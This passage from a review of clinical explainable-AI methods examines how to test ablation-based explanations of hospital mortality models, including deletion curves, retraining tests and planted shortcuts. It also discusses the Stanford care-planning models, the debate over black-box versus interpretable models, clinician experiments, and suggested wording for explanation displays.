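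Covert and colleagues measured how much the choice of deletion method matters, using 100 images of handwritten digits. They combined five ways of removing pixels with five ways of summarising the effect, and ranked the pixels with each of the 25 combinations. Then they deleted pixels in order of rank and measured how much the classifier's error grew. They ran this test three times, first replacing deleted pixels with zeros, then using a surrogate model that imitates the original, and then using a new model trained on incomplete images. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

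| Explanation method | Test with zeros | Test with surrogate | Test with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, single deletion | 4.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Zeros, Shapley values | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Surrogate, single deletion | 1.49 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Surrogate, Shapley values | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

Shapley values based on zeros scored more than twice as high as those based on the surrogate when the test used zeros, but almost seven times lower when the test used the surrogate. Testing with the new model isn't neutral either, even though no explanation method used it, because it approximates conditional removal, as the surrogate does. Covert and colleagues also point out that this test measures the information in the pixels instead of faithfulness to the original model.

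Shapley values beat single deletion in every column. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the test, which, like the Shapley calculation, removes sets of every size. Single deletion is guaranteed an advantage only at the first step, and it can lose that advantage later if pixels or codes overlap.

One remedy is to keep the ranking fixed and vary the deletion rule. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) ranks the segments of a time series once, then tests the ranking by replacing segments with zeros, equal weights, or the average from the training data. It uses random and reversed rankings as controls. If a ranking does well under all three rules, its success is not just due to sharing a rule with the test. But if a hospital only wants to know what the model returns for a corrected record, zeros are the right choice for both the explanation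 and the test.

Another test checks whether the influences predict the effect of deleting several codes together. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the score drop an explanation implies and the actual drop. In the earlier "either" model, both cancer codes have an influence of zero, which implies no drop when both are deleted, but the score drops by 0.80, so the squared difference is 0.64. This difference reveals the overlap between the codes, which the list of influences doesn't show. The test works only if the analyst deletes codes in groups, because deleting one at a time would produce no difference.

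### Removal followed by retraining

In a deletion curve, the score may fall because the shortened record resembles no real patient. The remove-and-retrain test avoids this problem by training a new model on the shortened records. The analyst deletes, say, the highest-ranked 10% of features from all the training and test records, retrains, and compares the new model's accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. A better ranking causes a larger drop in accuracy relative to random deletion.

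Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) used this test in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, on models that predict death in hospital from 43,005 intensive-care stays. They chose it because nobody knows the true importance of each feature in such data. ArchDetect, a method that also accounts for interactions between features, did best on every model they tried.

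Retraining still requires a value to replace the removed features. *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* compares seven explanation methods on brain scans and replaces the removed features with zero. Zero is reasonable there because the features are correlations, and a correlation of zero means no relationship. In a table of code counts, zero means the code is absent, so if the deleted codes differ from patient to patient, the retrained model cannot distinguish a deleted code from one that was never there.

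Overlapping features make the test less sensitive because a new model can recover much of the lost information from the remaining features. Sood ran the test in reverse on a model that predicts death from MIMIC-III data with an AUROC of 0.838, retraining it on only the features and time windows that each method ranked highest.

| How the retained features were chosen | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|
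| TIME, Sood's own method | 0.835 |
| Shuffling single time steps | 0.837 |
| Replacing values with zero | 0.818 |
| At random, average of 20 models | 0.801 |
| LIME | 0.784 |

Choosing features at random loses only 0.037, which leaves little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. The random models also varied by about 0.015, so the result for zeros is barely distinguishable from chance. Like retraining ablation, the test does not describe the hospital's installed model.

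### Data with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by generating the data themselves. Sood created 100 artificial datasets with ten time-varying features, five of which determined the outcome, and compared explanation methods on a model for each. Replacing values with zero identified 67.6% of the features that determined the outcome, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. TIME identified 93.0%, and only 3.7% of the features it reported were irrelevant.

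The design favoured TIME in two ways. Each driver acted through one continuous time window, which is the pattern that TIME searches for. The models also responded weakly to the other five features, which Sood had added as noise. Zeroing picks up any change in output, so its score fell when it correctly detected some of these responses. The test therefore measured how well a method finds the features that drive the outcome, not the features that the model responds to.

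A planted shortcut comes closer to testing faithfulness, because the analyst can confirm that the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey describe this protocol for text classifiers, where researchers insert a telltale word. For hospital records, it could work like this:

1. Invent a code and add it to the records of 90% of the patients who died and 5% of those who survived.
2. Train a model on the altered records.
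3. Add the code to new records and confirm that their scores rise.
4. Explain the scores of patients who have the code and count how often it ranks first.

If 7% of all patients die, the death rate is 58% among those with the invented code and less than 1% among those without it. Any accurate model will use such a code, so an explanation that leaves it out has failed.

Single deletion would probably pass a test with one invented code, because nothing else in the record overlaps with that code. In a harder version, the analyst plants two codes that always appear together. If the model needs only one of them, deleting either changes its output little, and both could be missing from the list of important codes. Neither version tests the installed model, since the analyst has to train a new one on the altered records.

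### Stability and agreement

An explanation that changes completely after a trivial change to the record is a poor basis for a decision. At Stanford, moving the prediction date by one day can push an entry from the 30-day window into the next. If the score hardly moves but the top five codes change, a clinician should not read much into their order. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure of this called max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes by no more than a set amount. Instability may come from the model, however, since a faithful explanation of an erratic model will also be erratic. Stability alone does not make an explanation useful, because a list that always put age first would be perfectly stable.

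Retraining the same model with a different random start can also change the list of reasons. In the earlier example with a cancer code (A) and a chemotherapy code (B), 980 of every 1,000 patients had both codes or neither. If one training run produces a model that uses only A, and another produces a model that uses only B with the same weight, the two models give identical scores to those 980 patients. Deleting A changes the first model's score substantially but doesn't change the second's, and each explanation is faithful to its own model. The reasons a clinician sees therefore depend on which model the hospital installed.

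If someone scrambles the model, the explanation should change. Researchers check this by replacing the trained weights with random ones or by training on shuffled outcomes. According to Sarpong and Commey, two methods for explaining image classifiers, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test with random weights. Ablation should pass easily because it calculates every influence from the model's own outputs. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the model.

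Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because two methods that both delete one code at a time will both overlook overlapping codes. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Zeroing gave code A an influence of 0.25 and conditional removal gave it 0.02, yet neither is wrong. Sarpong and Commey advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, removal rule and reference value, and then to measure the sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. Faithfulness metrics also disagree, and a method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

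A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations look innocent.

### Two models that read whole timelines

Recent work on models that read a patient's full list of events judges explanations mostly by plausibility. Huang and colleagues' X-FEMR method explains a 141-million-parameter model through a smaller model that imitates it. They score the explanations by the share of important events that belong to clinically validated types. These types include diagnoses and vital signs for predicting a long hospital stay, and are the measurements in a standard early-warning score for predicting a transfer to intensive care.

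| Prediction | Important events | Of a validated type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 7,296 | 2,257 | 0.31 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 7,305 | 1,985 | 0.27 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations align well with clinical knowledge. But they don't report how much agreement to expect by chance, and heart rate and blood pressure are among the most common entries in a hospital record. If 31% of all events in these records were of a validated type, picking events at random would produce the same share. Even a much higher share would not show that the explanations match how the model works, because it measures only their agreement with clinical knowledge.

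How faithful the explanations are to the large model depends on how well the small model imitates it. For intensive-care transfers, the small model had an accuracy of 99.4% and found 25% of the positive cases. Both figures can be true only if fewer than 1% of the test cases were positive. Actual transfers made up 4.4% of the data, but the large model flagged only about 1% of patients, so the scores appear to measure agreement with the large model's alerts. If so, the small model reproduced a quarter of the large model's transfer alerts and 60% of its long-stay alerts, and 59% of the small model's long-stay alerts were for patients the large model did not flag. The small model also reads at most 2,048 events, fewer than the average record contains. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the two models. They could test the explanations directly by deleting the top-ranked events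 and rerunning the large model.

In *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) explain their model, BERT-LER, directly, without a second model that imitates it. They use Integrated Gradients with a reference that corresponds to no patient, a row of zeros in the model's internal representation. They preferred this method to deleting events because the computation it needs does not grow with the length of the record.

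The top-ranked events for predicting loss of asthma control included asthma severity codes, inhaler prescriptions and obesity. Du and colleagues found that these broadly agreed with known risk factors and with the leading features of two other models. Neither comparison tests faithfulness, because different models can learn the same associations while an explanation still misrepresents one of them. In predictions of anemia test results, the explanation gave weight to the drug hydroxyurea, for which the researchers found limited support in the literature. That makes hydroxyurea a less plausible predictor, but the model may well respond to it.

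Du and colleagues also trained a version of the model on which laboratory tests each patient had, without the results. Its AUROC for anemia was 0.787, compared with 0.910 for the full model, so the results carry useful information. This comparison does not show that the explanation attributes predictions to the right results. The researchers describe their validation as qualitative and leave formal tests of faithfulness and stability to future work. Such tests need not take much computation, since a ten-step deletion curve requires eleven model runs per patient, however long the record is.

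### A checklist for reporting

Many of these problems are hard to spot because papers leave out how their explanations were produced. Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using this kind of explanation should report. The Stanford palliative-care paper predates the checklist by years, but it illustrates what the items would reveal.

| Item to report | Stanford explanation |
|---|---|
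| Model and the output explained | Probability in the 2017 paper, log-probability in the 2018 one |
| What counts as a feature, and how the list is displayed | All occurrences of a code; top five per category, without deletions that raise the score |
| Reference value | Zero for codes and age, the other sex for sex |
| Removal rule | Zeroing, with all other codes left in place |
| Combinations tested | One code at a time, from the full record |
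| Mathematical guarantees | None stated; influences need not add up to the score |
| Approximation and randomness | No sampling, but the handling of summary statistics is unclear |
| Check with a scrambled model or shuffled outcomes | None |
| Tests of faithfulness and stability | None |
| Known failures that apply | Overlapping codes and off-distribution inputs |

Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its weakest item covers tests and asks for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. A team that explains its model by zeroing codes could meet the faithfulness requirement with a deletion curve that also uses zeros. Requiring a second deletion rule and a comparison with deleting codes in random order would make the item much harder to pass automatically.

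## Whether clinicians should be shown the explanation

A hospital that has checked its explanations must still decide who sees them. Developers can use them to look for faults in a model. Researchers disagree about whether a list of influential codes helps a clinician who has only a few minutes to consider one patient's score. The Stanford team published such lists in 2017 and 2018, but the care-planning system that Stanford's hospital later installed does not display them.

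### Reasons to show it

For Avati and colleagues, the value of an explanation depends on how the prediction is used. If a model made clinical decisions automatically, practitioners would need to trust it, and explanations could help build that trust. Their model only suggests whose chart to read, and a palliative-care doctor decides what to do next. The explanation therefore only has to convince the doctor that the suggestion is worth her time.

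They also see explanations as an early warning. If the reasons stop making sense, the hospital's patients may have changed since training, and the model may need retraining. This would catch only some changes. If the hospital started scanning every new admission, scan visits would climb to the top of many lists, including those of patients who are not very ill, and a doctor might notice. But a change in coding habits can leave the explanations looking the same, as in the earlier diabetes example, and the hospital would have to compare predicted with actual deaths to notice.

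Showing clinicians the list of codes can also expose a wrong entry in a patient's record, such as the mistaken brain-tumour code at Stanford, which no average measure of accuracy would reveal. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research group, points out that clinicians may base a decision partly on a model but still face the legal consequences if it is wrong, so it is understandable that they ask to see how the model reached its output.

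*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on interviews in which clinicians wanted to know which variables had driven a prediction, both for the individual patient and in general. They also regarded a statement of how certain the model was as a kind of explanation.

### What Stanford displayed

Three later Stanford systems handled the question differently. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the care-planning flag on the general medicine service comes from gradient-boosted trees with 13,189 features. Apart from demographic details such as age and sex, the features are laboratory and procedure orders from the past year's hospital stays. A list of influential features would therefore be mostly orders that the hospital's own staff had placed.

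A second system uses the Deterioration Index to warn of patients who may soon need intensive care. Epic, which makes Stanford's record software, supplies the index, a logistic regression on 31 physiological measures. Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023) describes a weekly email that doctors in two oncology clinics received about their upcoming patients with metastatic cancer.

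| System | What staff see | Reasons displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Care-planning flag | High risk or not, with a prompt to document a conversation | No |
| Oncology email | Predicted survival in one of four ranges, such as 6 to 12 months | None described |
| Deterioration Index | A flag, an alert and the relative contribution of each measure | Yes |

Li and colleagues explain that the first and third systems show a flag instead of a number because neither model was tuned for calibration and the staff did not need an exact risk to agree on what to do next. The contributions in the Deterioration Index helped clinicians judge whether a prediction made sense. If a prediction was far from their own view, they could check whether one of the measures was wrong or out of date. Ablation can help clinicians find a miscoded diagnosis in the same way.

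Avati and colleagues had hoped that reasons would persuade busy doctors, but Li and colleagues found that doctors often did not need persuading. Physicians commonly said that the models were "not telling [them] anything that [they] don't already know", yet many had not acted on what they knew. The team responded by adding instructions. An alert for deterioration gives the risk (greater than 20%), the period (the next 6 to 18 hours) and whom to contact. In a survey of 19 medical residents about these alerts, 30% said they had recently assessed the patient anyway, and 14% said they disagreed with the model. Each percentage represents only a few people, and all of them used the system that displays reasons.

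To build trust, the team tested each model on local patients and shared the results, asked clinicians to record whether they agreed with predictions, and circulated success stories. The success stories are the weakest of these reasons for trust, because a team can find a few good outcomes for almost any model.

Conversations about care increased although clinicians saw no reasons for the predictions. In the oncology pilot, 25.1% of patients had documented care planning, compared with 3.7% across the cancer service. The clinics had also hired lay coaches who called patients, so how much the predictions contributed is unknown. On the general medicine service, the model flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays between July 2020 and January 2022, and staff kept to their target of documenting a conversation for 10% of them. Stanford Medicine reports that the oncology doctors learned about the model's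 limitations and were advised not to base treatment decisions on it. That warning addresses the mistake of reading the explanation as causal, and a hospital can give it to doctors whether or not it shows them a list of codes.

### The defence of the black box

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that hospitals should not expect explanations to create trust. Readers find it hard not to interpret an explanation causally. They may trust a model too much when its reasons fit what they already believe, or reject a sound model when its reasons conflict with clinical knowledge. Trust should come from validation and impact studies, which measure whether using the model improves decisions.

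Cases already described show how both errors could happen. An oncologist who sees liver cancer on the list for the Stanford patient who scored 0.909 may conclude that the model recognises advanced cancer, although the number of scan visits had a larger influence. A doctor could also conclude that the simulated kidney-disease model of Carriero and colleagues is broken because it gave older patients a lower risk, although that pattern was accurate for hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues therefore doubt that explanations are a good way to judge a model's credibility.

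Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, propose that a model should fail a plausibility check if its explanations rest mainly on features with no plausible mechanism linking them to the outcome. The Stanford network ranks patients accurately but might well fail this check, since scan visits do not cause death. The check is useful for deciding what to investigate, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a model that performs well on the patients it will be used for.

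Whether a doctor gains from rejecting predictions with odd-looking reasons depends on how often such reasons accompany wrong predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and 60 of them die within a year, about the precision of Stanford's care-planning flag. Suppose also that doctors ignore every flag whose reasons look odd.

| How often the reasons look odd | Correct flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Precision |
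|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of correct flags, 20% of wrong ones | 48 | 32 | 60% |
| 10% of correct flags, 40% of wrong ones | 54 | 24 | 69% |

In the first case, the doctors overlook 12 dying patients and gain nothing. In the second, they overlook six and avoid 16 unnecessary conversations. A hospital would have to measure these rates, because it cannot get them from a convincing list. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) similarly warns that an explanation can persuade people without giving them much evidence that the prediction is dependable.

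Four years earlier, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had made a broader case in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They considered current methods unlikely to bring the benefits supporters expected, which were winning health workers' trust, making decisions transparent and reducing bias. One of their objections concerns heat maps on X-rays. A map can highlight the region that mattered to a network without showing what in that region mattered, so readers tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Similarly, an ablation list can name scan visits, but the reader has to supply the reason the model responds to them.

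Lu and colleagues used validation to find a problem that a list of codes could not have revealed. They compared Stanford's care-planning model and another mortality model with clinicians' judgements of which patients might die. Both models missed more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". Race is not an input to either model, so no list of influences would have included it. After a presentation of the audit, all ten clinicians surveyed said that overall and subgroup performance would affect their decision to use the model. The audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, which is modest for a model that screens every patient on a service.

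Medicine also relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and doctors cannot always explain their own judgements. This is a strong argument for judging a model by validation rather than by its explanations, but a weaker one against using explanations to check a patient's record. Validation measures performance across a group, so a precision of 60% does not help a doctor find a patient whom the model flagged because of a clerical error.

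The argument also does not rule out explanations for developers. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems. CHAI gives a case from brain imaging in which a classifier correctly identified a cancer but was responding to the patient's eyeball. Developers now often remove eyes and skulls from such images before training. A developer has time to rerun the model, try other deletions and look at many patients, none of which a doctor can do during a ward round.

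### Models that are readable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should stop explaining black-box models and instead use models that people can understand. She argued that an explanation produced afterwards must be wrong for some cases, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself. She also argued that, for records with meaningful features, complicated models often predict little better than simple ones.

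Her first point applies only partly to ablation. Ablation reruns the real model, but a list of single deletions can still mislead when codes overlap.

Zhang and colleagues reply that readable models may lose accuracy in some settings. They accept explanations of complex models if developers test their stability, report them openly and validate them clinically, but they want a readable model as a benchmark. Lu and colleagues' audit on Stanford's general medicine service provides such a comparison, because the other model they audited was a logistic regression with 46 features, also from Epic.

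| | Logistic regression, 46 features | Boosted trees, 13,189 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff for a flag | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Patients flagged | 11% | 38% |
| Share of at-risk patients found | 20% | 69% |

The readable model found far fewer of the patients whom clinicians considered at risk, at least partly because its cutoff was higher and so flagged fewer patients. The result therefore leaves open whether the 13,143 additional features improved the ranking of patients, which is what matters for Rudin's second point.

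*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a less accurate model may still do more good, because the benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret its output. If a black box finds 70 of 100 patients who need care and doctors act on half of those findings, 35 get help. If an interpretable model finds only 60 but doctors act on 70% of its findings, 42 get help. This is possible, but the two rates of action have to be measured. At Stanford, habit and lack of time seem to have limited action at least as much as disbelief did.

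Readability does not prevent causal misreading either, since the warning of Carriero and colleagues covers fully transparent models too.

### Experiments with clinicians

One objection to showing clinicians the explanation is that they may misread it as causal. In CHAI's example, a model flags a patient for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading contributor. A clinician may naturally conclude that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, although the explanation shows only what the model used. CHAI responds that health workers are used to subtle distinctions and can decide for themselves how useful explanations are once they understand this danger. This is plausible, but CHAI's post includes no test of it.

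A recent study offers some indirect evidence. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems looked at five patients whom a neural network had flagged for deterioration. For each patient they saw three explanations in random order:

- an attribution, which gave each reading a score for how much it moved the prediction
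- a counterfactual, which showed changed readings that would bring the patient below the alert level
- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high

Before and after seeing each explanation, participants ranked the five features they thought indicated high risk. They also rated their agreement with statements, such as that the explanation had increased their trust in the model, from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

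| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model increased | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Understanding of the model increased | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions, the explanation type closest to an ablation list, came first on every measure, and Brown and colleagues recommend them as the main format. But their advantage in the ratings was only about a fifth of a point, and when participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

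The study gives stronger evidence that clinicians like explanations than that explanations help. All five patients were realistic high-risk cases, and the researchers had altered some of their readings to raise the risk further. Participants therefore never had to recognise a wrong alert, and trusting the model more was always the easy answer. No group worked without explanations. The changed rankings are also ambiguous. Brown and colleagues regard them as the benefit of a second opinion, but participants were ranking signs of the patient's danger and revised that ranking after learning what moved a model. Some may have confused the two, which clinicians are supposed to keep separate under CHAI.

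A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in December 2023, tested how wrong predictions affect clinicians. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some participants saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for instance by making one predict pneumonia too often in old patients. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

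| Model | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and showing explanations recovered only about two of those points, a difference that chance could explain. The study used images, and a list of codes might work better because it would name "age", whereas a heat map only colours part of a picture. A similar trial is needed before assuming so.

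Predictions can change clinicians' judgments even without an explanation. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which 51 oncologists estimated the survival of three fictional patients with lung cancer, then saw an estimate from a hypothetical black box. Their accuracy, measured against a published prognostic index, started at 54.9% and improved by 20.9% on average. This influence is helpful if the model's estimate is right. Together with the results for biased models, the experiment suggests that the model's accuracy matters more to patients than whether clinicians see an explanation.

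Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies of explanations in clinical risk prediction from 2019 to 2024 and found that only a minority involved clinicians in validation. They propose three stages of evidence. The first, which is the minimum, is agreement with medical knowledge and expert review. The second is the effect on decisions (accuracy, time and confidence), and the third is use and outcomes in ordinary work. Rongali and colleagues' comparison of physicians' ratings with ablation influences belongs to the first stage. Jabbour and colleagues reached the second, with a different kind of explanation. The Stanford projects reached the third for predictions, but they did not compare displays with and without reasons.

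### Wording for an ablation display

If a hospital shows ablation results, its wording should distinguish between the record, the model and the patient. The published Stanford tables label their sections "Top Diagnostic factors" and "Top Medication factors", which readers can easily mistake for risk factors.

| Usual wording | Likely misreading | Wording that matches the calculation |
|---|---|---|
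| Top diagnostic factors | These conditions put the patient in danger | Diagnosis entries whose removal changes the score most |
| Darbepoetin: 0.0619 | The drug adds six points to the risk of death | Without the darbepoetin entry, the score would be about 0.85 instead of 0.91 |
| Risk if the patient did not have liver cancer | The risk after a cure | Score if the liver cancer code were missing and the rest of the record stayed the same |
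| Scan visits: 19 | The scans are harmful | The patient had 19 scan visits, and removing them from the record lowers the score |
| An empty list of drugs | The patient takes no drugs | Either "No drug entries" or "Removing any one drug entry does not lower the score" |

For an invented patient who scores 0.62 at a hospital with an alert level of 0.50, a complete display could read:

A clinician could see that the model estimates a 62% risk of death within 12 months, above the alert level of 50%, and that about 60 of 100 earlier patients with similar scores at the same hospital died within 12 months. The display could also show that the estimate would be 55% without the liver cancer code (3 entries, latest 24 June), 54% without the 12 scan visits, 44% without both, and 66% without the routine cholesterol test. It would include a note that these figures show how the model responds to entries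 in the record, not what caused the illness or what a treatment would do. The note would ask the clinician to check that the entries are correct and not to start or stop treatment because of the list.

Each line addresses a problem with the original format. Bakumenko and colleagues found that clinicians want a measure of certainty, which the figure for earlier patients provides. The third deletion shows that removing both entries cancels the alert, while removing either one alone does not. The fourth deletion raises the score, and the Stanford procedure leaves out deletions of this kind. The dates let a doctor find a wrong entry quickly.

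A hospital whose scores are poorly calibrated should leave out the percentages, as Stanford did. It can still report which deletions would remove the flag, in this case deleting the cancer code and the scan visits together. It should then also say whether the patient's score is close to the cutoff, because almost any deletion removes the flag from a patient just above it.

Length is also a drawback. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of the 39 participants preferred attributions that listed only the few most important features. Four deletions and a short warning are probably near the limit of what a busy reader will take in, and the rest can go on a second screen.

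Nobody has tested this wording, but a hospital could test it with a few dozen clinicians before installing anything. It would randomly assign them to the old or the new format and plant a wrong code in some of the records. The results that matter are how many planted errors each group finds and how each group answers the question "Would stopping this drug lower the patient's risk?" The correct answer is that they cannot know this from the display. Ratings of trust would add little, because clinicians in earlier studies reported more trust without having to show that the model deserved it.
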